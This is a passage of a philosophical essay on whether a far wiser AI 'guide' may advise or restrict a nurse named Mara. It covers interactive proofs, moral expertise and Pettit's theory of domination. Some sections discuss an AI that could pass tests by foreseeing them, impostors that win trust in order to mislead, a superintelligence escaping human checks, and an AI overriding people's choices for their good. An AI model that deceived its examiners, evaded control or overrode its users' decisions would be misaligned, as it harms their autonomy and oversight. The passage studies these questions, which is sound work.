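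If the guide advises people instead of stopping them, some will go ahead anyway, and their results will test its forecasts without a lottery. Hearing a forecast may change how people run their restaurants, so the guide could also seal some forecasts in envelopes to be opened three years later. The evidence that advice produces is a reason to start a new guide at the lower end of the scale of guidance and let it do more only after it has built up a record. Even then, its record on failures would stop growing once it began to veto the restaurants it expected to fail.

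Neither remedy tests whether nursing would have been *better* for Mara, because she can live only one of the two lives and no forecast includes a standard for comparing them.

### How a weak examiner can test a strong one

Mara doesn't always have to wait for the future, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. A guide that kept solving such problems would prove its skill to someone who couldn't solve them herself.

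Other claims are harder to check, and for some of these an examiner can use an interactive proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali, Charles Rackoff and other computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s. A weak examiner, the verifier, puts a series of unpredictable questions to a much stronger party, the prover, who may be dishonest. The verifier chooses the questions so that the prover can always answer them if its claim is true, but will probably be caught if it is false.

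The standard illustration involves a colour-blind person with two balls that look identical to her. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. She can test whether he can tell them apart as follows:

1. She holds one ball in each hand and lets him see them.
2. She puts her hands behind her back and secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the balls, and if it lands tails, she leaves them where they were.
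3. She shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.
4. She repeats this twenty times.

If he can see the difference, he will be right every time. If he can't, he has a one in two chance in each round and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing all twenty. If he passes, she has excellent evidence of a difference she will never see. The method works because she knows the answer to each question, even though she couldn't have answered it in his place.

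A verifier can be far less capable than the party it checks. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier that can do only fairly quick calculations can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take longer than the age of the universe. Socrates was therefore wrong to think that only an expert can examine another expert.

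Mara could use a similar test for the guide's business sense. She could collect the first-year accounts of old restaurants, some of which later closed, remove anything that identifies them, and show them to the guide in random order. She knows what happened to each restaurant but couldn't have predicted it from the accounts. If the guide keeps identifying the ones that closed, it can probably see something in the figures that she can't.

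Such a test may prove less than it seems to. In the game with the balls, the friend might be spotting a scratch, so passing shows that he can tell the balls apart but not that they differ in colour. With the guide, there is a further problem because the test relies on a secret coin toss. A being that could foresee how the coin would land could pass without detecting any difference at all. Mara would still have evidence of a remarkable ability, but she might mistake foresight for the ability she meant to test.

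The test also doesn't show how the guide will use its ability. A friend who can tell red from green may still lie about which ball is red. Adapting the test to values wouldn't show that the guide's values are sound, either. Mara could write descriptions of two lives, shuffle them repeatedly and ask the guide each time which life is better. If it always picked the same one, she would know that it can tell them apart and ranks them consistently. But a guide that had good and bad reversed would be just as consistent. Mara can catch her friend's mistakes about the swap because she knows what she did with the balls, but she has no independent record of which life is better.

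### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen describes which subjects allow such checks. He calls a subject obvious if ordinary adults can recognise success in it, as they can in axe-throwing, and subtle if only experts can. A subtle subject may be linked to an obvious one. Most people can't tell good particle physics from bad, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. A cognitive island is a subtle subject with no link to an obvious one, so only experts can recognise expertise in it. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

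Anyone can check the guide's forecasts about restaurants and illnesses by seeing how they turn out. There is probably no similar check for its standard of what makes a life go well. Mara could learn little about that standard from a long record of accurate forecasts, because guides with different theories of well-being could make identical forecasts and still recommend different choices.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded in 2007 that nobody can use moral experts, because the people who need them can't recognise them and the people who can recognise them don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between, and that partial experts can recognise better ones. He gives several examples:

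- One friend reaches immediately the moral conclusions that I reach after a month.
- Another agrees with me on most matters, so I trust him on racial sensitivity, where I know I have a blind spot.
- An academic adviser keeps giving me new arguments that I accept after thinking them over.
- A fourth person explains my own intuitions better than I can.

These are convincing reasons to trust a human friend, but weaker reasons to trust the guide. Suppose Mara spends a month on a moral question, then opens an envelope containing the guide's own answer, written on the first day. If the answers match, the guide may have good moral judgement, or it may merely have foreseen her conclusion. The same applies to agreement on matters outside her blind spot. The other two examples depend on her finding an argument or explanation convincing, and a guide that can predict her reactions could make bad ones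 convincing too. She might still find the envelope useful, since it would tell her today what she would think in a month. But that would only be a reason to use the guide as a shortcut to her own judgement, not evidence that its judgement was better.

People who choose advisers using their own moral judgement also risk making its faults worse. If that judgement is badly wrong, they will tend to trust advisers with the same faults, who will then make them more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. If Mara cares far too much about security, a guide that puts security first will impress her, and a few years of its advice may leave her caring about security even more. One proposed solution is to listen to everybody instead of choosing. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, this spread true beliefs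 only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

Even if Nguyen's argument is right, Mara can learn something about the guide's values. If the guide recommended torturing a neighbour for fun, she could reject it without much moral expertise. But her judgement can only rule out values that seem wrong to her, and we might expect a far wiser being to disagree with her sometimes because she is mistaken.

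### Must people be able to recognise an authority?

Raz thinks that people must be able to recognise a legitimate authority. On his view, Mara must be able to know that the guide meets his two conditions: she does better by obeying it, and the matter isn't one she should decide for herself. Otherwise, her belief in its authority would be haphazard. Adriana Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021) gives three reasons to doubt that people can meet this requirement.

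Her first reason is that accepting something is different from believing it. We can act on an assumption without thinking it true, as scientists sometimes do with a theory. If Mara would do better by treating the guide as an authority, she has a reason to do so, but not necessarily a reason to believe that it is one. Someone might reply that acceptance is enough, but Placani answers that it would still be different from belief. Raz has a better reply. On his theory, an authority is normally legitimate because it meets the conditions, so evidence that the guide meets them is evidence that it is legitimate, and belief is an appropriate response to evidence. This reply is incomplete, because Raz allows that other moral considerations sometimes matter too.

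The second reason is that Mara may be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it herself. Raz admits that in such cases it can be undetermined whether she is subject to an authority. This limits his theory only modestly, since it doesn't affect matters she is happy to delegate, such as the choice of premises.

Placani's third reason is that Raz never fully explains what it is to conform to "right reason", so people have no clear way to test whether an authority helps them do it. Pre-emption makes this worse, because Mara isn't supposed to act on her own view of the reasons and may never discover whether a directive was correct. A defender could reply that people consult an authority so that they don't have to know the right answer themselves. Placani accepts that, but thinks they still need some test of whether the authority has succeeded. Mara can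 test advice about the choice of premises by looking at the takings, but she has no similar test for advice about how to live, which is the problem Nguyen's island illustrates.

Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that when expertise justifies authority, it does so by compensating for the weaknesses of the person who obeys. If Mara is as bad at identifying the expert as she is at finding the right answer, obedience replaces one problem with another. Viehoff therefore argues that she must be better at judging who has authority than at answering the questions the authority would settle, and usually much better.

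Some arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose several beings claim to be the guide, and Mara has to pick one and obey it. The real guide is right 95% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. How good she has to be at picking depends on how bad the impostors are:

| How often an impostor is right | How often she must pick the real guide to gain by obeying |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 44% |
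| 20% | More than 67% |
| Never | More than 74% |

So Viehoff's requirement is too strong if the impostors are merely incompetent, because Mara can gain by obeying even if she picks the real guide less than half the time. The requirement is about right if an impostor would mislead her every time. An impostor that skilled would also be the hardest to detect, since it could give good advice until she trusted it.

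Viehoff thinks the problem is especially serious for moral expertise. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, but she can assess a moral adviser's past judgements only by using her own moral judgement. He acknowledges one exception. If Mara often disagrees with an adviser at first and comes round to the adviser's view after thinking it over, she has reason to follow that adviser when she has no time to think. Like Nguyen's examples, these changes of mind are better evidence about a human adviser than about a guide that can foresee or influence what she will come to think.

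People could also benefit from obeying an expert without knowing that it is one. Young children obey their parents just because of who they are, and do better as a result. A society might have a custom of obeying whoever lives in a certain palace, and do well as long as the guide lives there. Viehoff replies that power is attractive, so others will try to get into the palace without acquiring the wisdom. People who don't know why the custom works won't notice when it stops working. Parents are different because the state can step in if they fail, whereas a ruler usually has nobody above him to do so.

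His conclusion is mainly about political authority, which has to bind most members of a society. People with different moral views will recognise different experts, so no expert is likely to have authority over nearly everyone in a morally diverse society. Even if there were only one guide, people who value security might have reason to obey it when people who value adventure don't. But the guide could still have authority over Mara alone.

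The guide could also avoid the hardest part of the problem by giving conditional directives. Viehoff describes a doctor on a plane who tells another passenger how to resuscitate someone. The doctor doesn't need to be good at judging whether people should save lives, because his orders bind the passenger only if she already has reason to save this one. Viehoff sets such cases aside because governments give unconditional directives. The guide could tell Mara to stay in nursing if she most wants a secure living. She could test the forecast behind that directive by checking the guide's record with other people's careers, and she would decide for herself whether security is what she most wants.

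## Whether knowing better gives a right to restrict

Suppose the guide passes every test Mara can devise, and she comes to accept that it knows better than she does. She then has good reason to listen to it, but that doesn't settle whether it may stop her when she won't listen. Philosophers have mostly discussed this second question when asking who should govern a state.

### The expert/boss fallacy

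The argument for rule by the wise, or epistocracy, has three premises:

1. Political questions have right answers.
2. Some people know those answers better than others do.
3. The people who know better should rule.

The guide knows better by stipulation, at least about where choices lead, so it is hard to argue against it by denying, as many democrats do, that there are right answers or that a few people know them better than everyone else.

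The political philosopher David Estlund attacks the third premise instead. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, he calls the step from knowing better to ruling the expert/boss fallacy. He agrees with defenders of epistocracy that nobody would settle a medical emergency by a vote, but says that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from expertise.

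He tests the third premise by applying it to religion. If knowing best were enough to give someone the right to rule, we could settle whether Catholics may rule everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism is true. Anyone who accepts the premise must also accept that followers of the true religion may rule her, even if she has mistakenly concluded that it is false.

Estlund thinks knowledge is relevant to authority. A jury's verdict binds people partly because trials tend to reach the truth, and a coin toss wouldn't bind them. But the verdict binds them even when it is wrong. A vigilante who punishes a man after a proper acquittal acts immorally, even if the man was guilty, so being right about his guilt doesn't entitle the vigilante to punish him.

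### Acceptable to whom?

Estlund explains the fallacy by arguing that a claim to know better can justify someone's authority only if it is acceptable to all qualified points of view. He doesn't say exactly which points of view qualify, but he excludes crazy and vicious ones. A racist's objection to equal rights therefore carries no weight, but an atheist's objection to Catholic rule counts even if the pope has "a pipeline to God's will".

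Some critics say that only true points of view should be able to defeat a justification. Estlund's reply is essentially his example of a pope who really does know God's will. It won't persuade anyone who thinks such a pope should rule, but most people probably share Estlund's intuition that he shouldn't.

The guide could meet part of this requirement. Its forecasts might become acceptable to every qualified point of view because people can check them, but its standard for what makes a life go well probably couldn't, since people have no way to check it. A government could perhaps rely on the forecasts, but it couldn't use the guide's view of the good life to justify ruling people who reasonably reject that view.

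When the guide wants authority over Mara alone, it seems natural to require only that its claim be acceptable to her. That requirement protects her if she doubts that the guide knows better and her doubts are neither crazy nor vicious. But she has come to accept that it knows better, so the requirement is met and no longer protects her. She can still ask what makes the guide her boss. Estlund says in *On Bosses*, published in Cato Unbound, that "because I know best" would not justify rule by his own mother, even if she did know best.

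Estlund does think the question sometimes has a good answer, but one of his own, normative consent, doesn't seem to help the guide. He argues that if it would be wrong for people to refuse consent to an authority, the authority binds them as if they had consented. In a place without criminal courts, for instance, it would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent jury system. Other people need the courts, whereas nobody else needs the guide to settle what Mara does with her savings. Her refusal might be foolish, but it is hard to see how it would be wrong. Estlund also doesn't extend normative consent to coercion, so even if it gave her a duty to obey, it wouldn't permit the guide to freeze her account.

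### What carries over from politics

The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to rule. Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him as saying that a nutritionist may not force a diet on him, even if it would be good for him. He bases his case for epistocracy instead on what he calls the anti-authority tenet: if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that justifies not giving them political authority over others. On this view, experts don't need a special right to power, because the problem is that incompetent voters have power over everybody else.

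This is a good reply to Estlund about voting, but it doesn't carry over to Mara's life. Her vote helps decide what happens to other people, while putting her own savings into a restaurant mainly puts Mara herself at risk. The tenet would apply if she were investing her parents' savings without asking them. Otherwise Brennan's argument doesn't give the guide a right to restrict her, and his nutritionist example supports leaving the choice to her.

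Politics also differs from private life in that somebody has to make a single decision for everyone. Whether the experts or the voters make it, each voter has to live with other people's choices. But if the guide stays out of Mara's career, the decision falls to Mara, whose life it is. So the case against the third premise is stronger for one person's own affairs than for a state's.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), argues that Estlund's objection fails to block every form of epistocracy. He offers a more modest reason to reject the third premise, which is that the available options may depend on who is choosing. A mediocre choice from a good set can be better than the best choice from a poor one. Suppose these are the values of Mara's options:

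| | Nursing | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| If the guide decides | 6 | 4 |
| If Mara decides | 8 | 7 |

Mara would choose the worse of her two options, but the result would be worth 7 to her, compared with 6 if the guide chose perfectly for her. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible if making the choice herself is part of what she values.

The argument shows that better judgement doesn't always produce better results. But it could also favour the guide, for example if banks offered cheap loans to anyone whose plans the guide had approved. Since the guide would know which set of options was better, it could decide case by case when to leave Mara alone. That would be welcome, but she would have no claim against the guide if it decided to interfere.

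### Darwall's financial expert

Raz's service conception seems to connect wisdom to authority, since it bases authority on how much better people do by following it. Stephen Darwall denies that this is enough to establish authority. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, sets out Darwall's counterexample and Raz's reply.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall imagines that he has prudential reasons to save for retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or others, and would do best by simply following a financial expert's directives. This seems to satisfy Raz's normal justification thesis. But the expert doesn't have practical authority over him, which is the standing to put him under a duty by telling him what to do. He may be foolish to ignore her, but he wouldn't be violating any right of hers. Darwall says that the benefits of obedience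 are the wrong kind of reason for authority, just as a bribe is the wrong kind of reason for believing something.

Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority, but denies that she satisfies his thesis. Suppose she tells Darwall that if he invests in a pension fund, he should choose a particular one. Once he believes her, he knows as much about that choice as she does, so he gains nothing by treating her opinion as an order. McBride finds two principles behind this reply. First, an authority doesn't satisfy the thesis on any point where the instruction leaves both parties knowing the same thing. Second, the person instructed must be able to know that the authority knows better. An instruction can still have authority when it does more than pass on knowledge, as when a legislator settles which side of the road to drive on.

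If Raz is right, the guide loses most of its authority over Mara by being candid with her. Once it tells her that the premises on the busier street are better and she believes it, she knows this too. The guide might keep some authority over coordination, such as which night each restaurant on the street should close, but hardly any over whether she should open a restaurant.

The reply doesn't deal with people who know what they should do and fail to do it. If Darwall believes the expert but keeps putting off the payments, he may do better by treating her advice as an order, even though they now know the same thing. It would be odd if his procrastination gave her a right to his obedience, so a version of the counterexample seems to survive. McBride notes that Raz doesn't regard the thesis as sufficient for authority in any case. But then something beyond the guide's wisdom is needed to turn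 its usefulness into a right.

### Himma's infallible director

In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007), the legal philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that even infallibility wouldn't give someone a right to restrict others. He imagines a director who is never wrong about what morality requires and always tells people to do exactly that. People ought to do what the director says, but only because they already had those obligations. If a man breaks a promise that the director told him to keep, he wrongs the person he made it to, but not the director.

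Himma accepts that obeying may be prudent. He thinks someone who knows that an adviser is infallible about her interests and always sincere might be justified in letting its directives replace her own judgement. The guide nearly fits this description. But Mara's reason to obey doesn't give the guide a right to her obedience. If she ignores the guide, she may harm herself, but she doesn't violate any duty to it.

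A right to use force would require still more. Himma points out that if someone else's child steals from you, the child wrongs you, but it would ordinarily be wrong for you to punish him. He also holds that a rule may be enforced only against people who are morally culpable for breaking it. Opening a restaurant that will fail isn't culpable, so the guide couldn't punish Mara for it. This argument is weaker against mere prevention, because Mill would let a bystander pull back the man on the unsafe bridge, who isn't culpable either. So the argument leaves open whether the guide may freeze Mara's account.

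Himma also compares two imaginary states whose citizens are equally fallible. In Consentia, the elected officials are no wiser than anyone else, but they listen to the citizens, who can remove them. In Coercia, the officials always enact what right reason requires, but they despise their subjects, wrongly consider them an inferior race and ignore everything they say. The subjects long to overthrow them. Himma thinks Coercia is clearly not legitimate, though it would be if satisfying the normal justification thesis were sufficient for legitimacy.

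Much of the example's force comes from the officials' racism, so it counts less against the guide than it seems to. The guide doesn't despise Mara and would hear her out. A fairer test would be a Coercia whose officials are kind and correctly believe that they make better decisions than their subjects. That state is harder to condemn, but its officials still impose their rule on people who have never agreed to it. Himma makes another point that doesn't depend on contempt. The thesis concerns only how well an authority identifies what people should do, so it places no limit on how the authority makes them do it. It would allow an otherwise legitimate state to execute people for parking in front of fire hydrants.

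### Is a true low opinion still disrespectful?

Even if the guide has no right to Mara's obedience, it might sometimes be permitted to restrict her. The objection from disrespect applies to the restriction itself. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) develops a version of this objection that builds on the work of Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong. In ordinary life, paternalism stings partly because the paternalist's low opinion of us is often false. But the guide is right that Mara judges consequences less well than it does.

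Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's in matters that are properly that person's to control. She called this an "intrusion into and insult to" the person's range of agency. It is an intrusion no matter whose judgement is better. If a friend secretly rewrites Mara's letter to her brother, he interferes with something that was hers to write, even if his version is kinder and more likely to end their quarrel. It is less clear how far he insults her if his opinion of her judgement is accurate. Cholbi treats the intrusion as fundamental and the insult as a result of it, so on his reading most of Shiffrin's objection stands even if the insult is doubtful. The objection still needs an account of which matters are Mara's to control, but her savings and her career are among the clearest cases.

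Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), puts more weight on the negative judgement. He thinks paternalism diminishes an adult's moral status by treating her as less able than the paternalist to pursue her own good, or as lacking that ability altogether. The comparison is a weaker objection when the guide is the paternalist. A citizen who treats another as less capable places himself above an equal, but the guide is more capable than everyone, so its judgement doesn't lower Mara relative to any other human.

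The charge that Mara lacks the ability to run her life is more serious than any the guide needs to make. She can form plans, revise them and follow an argument, so she has that ability, though she will sometimes use it badly. If the guide treats every foreseeable mistake as proof of incapacity, it judges her falsely and Quong's objection applies in full. It is much harder to say what is demeaning about merely believing, correctly, that she is about to lose her savings. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, objects that Quong's account would place impossible demands on people who have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. Any plausible version of his account must at least allow the guide to notice people's mistakes, since it can't help seeing them.

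Quong's defenders could reply that true judgements can still demean people. A dinner guest who takes over the cooking because he is the better cook insults his host, even if everyone agrees that he cooks better. That seems right, but the wrong is fairly small, and it may be smaller still if Fox (2019) is right that paternalists act out of care for the other person, which tempers the insult. The better explanation of the host's annoyance may be that it was his kitchen, which leads back to Shiffrin's view.

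In *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, Sládeček (2024) defends the older argument that people are the best judges of their own good, which Quong considers inadequate. Sládeček suggests reformulating it around particular situations in which a person's own judgement should be decisive. The guide predicts what will happen to Mara better than she can, but that doesn't refute the claim that some decisions should follow her judgement.

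### Cholbi's three powers

Cholbi gives the fullest answer to the problem of the true low opinion. He first divides the ability to choose into three powers: recognising options as worth considering, discriminating among them, and carrying out the choice. In *Identity Threat*, he illustrates them with Tina, who wants her sister Ursula to attend the more demanding of two universities. Tina could do any of the following:

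- She could post Ursula's application to the easier university too late, which interferes with carrying out the choice.
- She could exaggerate the nightlife near the demanding university, which interferes with discriminating among the options.
- She could throw away the easier university's letters so that Ursula never seriously considers it, which interferes with recognising the options.

Cholbi thinks each of these is more objectionable than the one before. What people consider worth choosing is more central to who they are than how they carry out a plan, and interfering with it also shows deeper mistrust. Ursula might admit that Tina is better at choosing universities, but she probably wouldn't admit that this entitles Tina to choose one for her.

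In Mara's case, this ranking doesn't match the scale from informing to commanding. A guide that hid every vacant restaurant from her so that the idea never seemed realistic would be steering, which is lower on the scale than vetoing. On Cholbi's view, this could still show more disrespect than openly refusing to release her savings after she had made up her mind. The refusal might be worse in other ways, since he allows that force and deception are separate wrongs. If she wants the restaurant only as a means to a secure living, he would say the refusal interferes with how she carries out her plan. If she wants it for its own sake, the refusal overrules her choice of ends, which is more serious.

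Cholbi argues that respect for a person's rational agency can't depend on her using it well, because anyone who reasons can make mistakes. On this view, the guide should defer to a person's rational powers even when it knows they are faulty. Cholbi borrows Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect, which holds that once people have a certain minimum of ability, we should refuse to count differences in ability among our reasons for treating them one way or another. He compares this to a judge who can't base a verdict on hearsay, even if the judge has heard it and believes it.

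This version holds even if the guide's opinion is true, because it doesn't assume that the opinion is false. Like Mill's threshold, it depends on whether Mara has the minimum, not on how far she falls short of the guide. A nurse with a risky business plan meets that minimum, though someone who has lost the capacity to deliberate might not.

Cholbi holds that paternalism always counts strongly against an act, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. An ordinary paternalist can seldom be sure of the benefit, whereas the guide always is. So the better the guide's foresight, the more often it could truthfully say that the benefit was large enough. Cholbi's theory explains why the guide needs a strong justification, but doesn't guarantee that it will rarely have one.

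### A parent, a doctor and the guide

Knowing better is only part of the reason parents and doctors may direct others, although they are the usual examples of authority based on knowledge.

A parent has the right to send a child to bed, but a stranger does not, even one who knows more about children's sleep. Himma explains a parent's right to punish an older child by the child's obligation to obey its parents in particular. Younger children also lack the minimum ability that Cholbi and Carter have in mind, and they usually acquire it as they grow up. Mara already has it, but she will never catch up with the guide, so if the gap between them justified parental control, it would do so for the rest of her life.

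A doctor's authority rests instead on the patient's permission. Mara may have excellent reason to follow her surgeon's recommendation, but the surgeon still needs her permission to operate. A better record wouldn't give a second surgeon the right to operate on her. The guide is most like the second surgeon. It may be the best adviser she could have, but she isn't its child and hasn't yet given it permission to do anything.

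### What each objection rules out for Mara

All of these objections allow the guide to inform Mara honestly and to advise her. But Cholbi adds a caveat from George Tsai that people can offer good reasons in a disrespectful way. If the guide gave her forty arguments on the morning she had to sign the lease, she would have no time to work out what they meant for her. The guide should give her its reasons early enough for her to think them through.

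The objections differ more about the other three degrees:

| Objection | Steering | Vetoing | Commanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estlund | Forbidden if it amounts to coercion | Forbidden if wisdom is the only justification | No duty to obey on the ground of wisdom alone |
| Darwall | Not addressed | Not addressed | No duty to obey |
| Himma | Not addressed | May not punish her; prevention is left open | No duty to obey |
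| Shiffrin | Objectionable if hidden or if it raises costs | Objectionable | Objectionable if enforced |
| Quong | Objectionable if it treats her as incapable | The same | The same |
| Cholbi | Needs strong justification, especially if it hides options | Needs strong justification | Needs strong justification if enforced |

The pension default that Mara knows about and can easily cancel should pass all six. A command that the guide does not intend to enforce should pass too, since Mara can treat "don't sign the lease" as unusually blunt advice.

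The case against a veto rests mainly on Shiffrin and Cholbi, because Darwall and Himma deny only that Mara must obey, and Estlund denies only that wisdom is a sufficient justification. To overcome Cholbi's presumption, the guide would have to show that a veto would give Mara a large benefit that a warning wouldn't. It might be able to show this if she had heard the warning and was still about to do something that would kill her. It would struggle to show this for the restaurant, because she would lose her savings but be glad she had tried.

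## Living under a power that rarely interferes

A guide that took these objections seriously would seldom veto anything. Suppose it lets Mara open the restaurant and leaves nearly all her other choices alone, but keeps the power to freeze her account or cancel her lease whenever it sees fit. She could go years without noticing this power. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be free during those years.

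### Interference and domination

Suppose that Mara makes 1,000 choices in a year, each between two options:

| What the guide does | Number of choices |
|---|---|
| Stops her from taking the option she chose | 2 |
| Lets her take the option she chose, but would have stopped her from taking the other | 300 |
| Would have let her take either | 698 |

If freedom is the absence of actual interference, the guide makes Mara unfree in only 2 of 1,000 choices. If closing an option she didn't want also counts, the number rises to 302. Republicans, meaning people in a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, would count all 1,000, because they think Mara depends on the guide's permission even in the 698 choices where it would have let her do as she liked.

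The philosopher Philip Pettit is the leading modern defender of this view. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that one person dominates another to the extent that:

1. she is able to interfere with some of the other person's choices
2. she can do this arbitrarily
3. those choices are open to the other person in the first place.

The guide meets the first and third conditions, since it can freeze an account that is Mara's to spend. The second condition is that the power is arbitrary, which for Pettit means that its holder can use it or not at will, and nothing forces him to follow the interests of the people it affects "according to their own judgements". Such power needn't be capricious or unfair. In later work, Pettit speaks instead of interference that the person affected doesn't control. The guide could therefore dominate Mara even if it never interfered with her money. A tax office can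 take her money every year without dominating her, provided that citizens can contest the tax and vote out the government that set it.

Pettit compares people in Mara's position to a horse whose rider has given it free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but only until the rider tightens the reins. He also imagines a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. Most people would say the slave isn't free, although nobody interferes with him.

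Someone who defines freedom as non-interference can reply that real masters die, lose their tempers and sell their slaves, so the slave runs a serious risk of interference later. Mara runs no such risk, because the example stipulates that her guide will never turn on her. If she still seems unfree in the 698 choices, Pettit's view explains why and the non-interference view doesn't. But she probably seems less clearly unfree than the slave, so the risk of later interference may be part of why he seems unfree.

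*Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that the mere capacity to interfere is far too broad a definition of domination as a social reality. Almost any strong stranger who passes Mara at night could rob her, but it would be odd to call him her master. The objection is weaker in the guide's case. The stranger will be gone in a minute and the police may catch him, whereas the guide has power over Mara wherever she goes and nobody can punish it for misusing that power.

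Pettit proposes the eyeball test as a rough criterion of freedom. Free people can look one another in the eye without having to bow and scrape. A nurse who feels she must laugh at a consultant's jokes fails the test. The test relies on people having an accurate sense of where they stand. Mara might feel at ease with the guide because she trusts it, but a guide that could foresee her reactions could make sure she felt that way, so her ease would be poor evidence that she was free.

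### Sparrow's argument against friendly masters

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. The philosopher Morgan Luck has reconstructed the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

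1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Whatever dominates us takes away our freedom, so we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. Anything able to interfere arbitrarily with our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence would be able to do that.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first premise has wide appeal, and Pettit adds that justice and democracy depend on freedom. The second treats domination as the opposite of freedom, and the third comes from Pettit's definition. Sparrow concentrates on the fourth, because a friendly machine's power might not seem arbitrary.

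Such a machine might interfere only when doing so served our interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used for people's good is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. Pettit calls paternalism an exemplar of domination because the paternalist acts on his own interpretation of someone's interests and discounts that person's own.

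The machine might instead ask us what we want and then carry it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this proposal, but he thinks a government's power must be "hostage to reason". The government has to listen to its citizens, and they have to be able to check its power if its reasons don't convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Writers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, we couldn't overthrow the machine, even if it listened to us well.

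Designers might also try to build a machine that would never wish us harm. Sparrow replies that we would still be at its mercy as long as it *could* harm us if it ever wanted to. He thinks our freedom would be safe only if the machine were incapable of wanting to act against our interests, and he has three doubts about this. A being with such limits on its desires may not be a genuine agent. Humans probably couldn't impose those limits on a superintelligence. And fixing its motives would also fix its idea of our interests, which might come to differ from ours.

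Sparrow's standard is arguably too lenient for a follower of Pettit. Even if the guide's nature made it unable to act against Mara's interests, it would still go by its own view of those interests, and she would have no control over when it stepped in. If it froze her account, it would be doing what Pettit says paternalists do.

Sparrow also predicts that people would try to please a superintelligence and find it hard to plan while worrying about its reactions. These problems matter less with a guide that never takes offence, though Mara might still stop considering plans she expected it to block. Sparrow allows that we might sometimes have reason to accept being pets, but only if the benefits were spectacular.

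### Luck's reply: would we want God to exist?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replaces the superintelligence in the argument with God. The conclusion then becomes that we should not want God to exist. This is awkward for pro-theists, Luck's term for people who want there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one.

Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must be perfectly good, since it knows which action is best and no irrational influence can keep it from acting on that knowledge. Luck's God must be able to intervene in the world but may never have done so.

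A pro-theist who finds Sparrow convincing about AI needs a relevant difference between the two beings. Luck looks for one in each of Sparrow's arguments:

- God would interfere only from good motives. So would a friendly AI, and we would control neither.
- God might consider our wishes before, say, flooding the world. But we could no more overthrow God than a superintelligence.
- God can't want to do evil, yet people don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. Hardwired friendliness therefore needn't prevent an AI from being an agent either.
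- We couldn't look God in the eye as an equal, so God fails the eyeball test too.

The parallel seems sound, but it doesn't force anyone to give up Sparrow's argument. Some people would gladly conclude that a universe without a God is better. Others may want God to exist for the sake of justice or an afterlife, and think these outweigh the loss of freedom. They can accept that God would dominate us. Luck accepts this too, and suggests that the pro-theist reject the first premise.

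He supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity develop technologies that make people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want to be optimally free instead of maximally free. An ideal dominator would give us as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to interfere when that was right, and it would always treat our loss of freedom as a reason not to interfere. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, for instance, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

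Luck uses parenthood as a familiar model. Anca Gheaus argued in 2021 that parents should have some power to interfere arbitrarily with their children, because removing it would damage the care and intimacy that children need. She also argued that parents should dominate their children as little as they can.

Neither example shows that the guide may dominate Mara for her own good. The AI in the better future protects the aliens, but Mara's restaurant doesn't threaten anyone. Children need parents because they can't yet look after themselves, and Luck says he isn't arguing that adults are in the same position. His revised premise permits domination for the right reasons, but leaves open whether an adult's own good is one of them. He and Sparrow also disagree less than they seem to, since both think losing freedom is bad but could be outweighed by something else. Luck isn't confident that a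 superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

### Frankfurt's intervener

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt invented an extreme case of unused power to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

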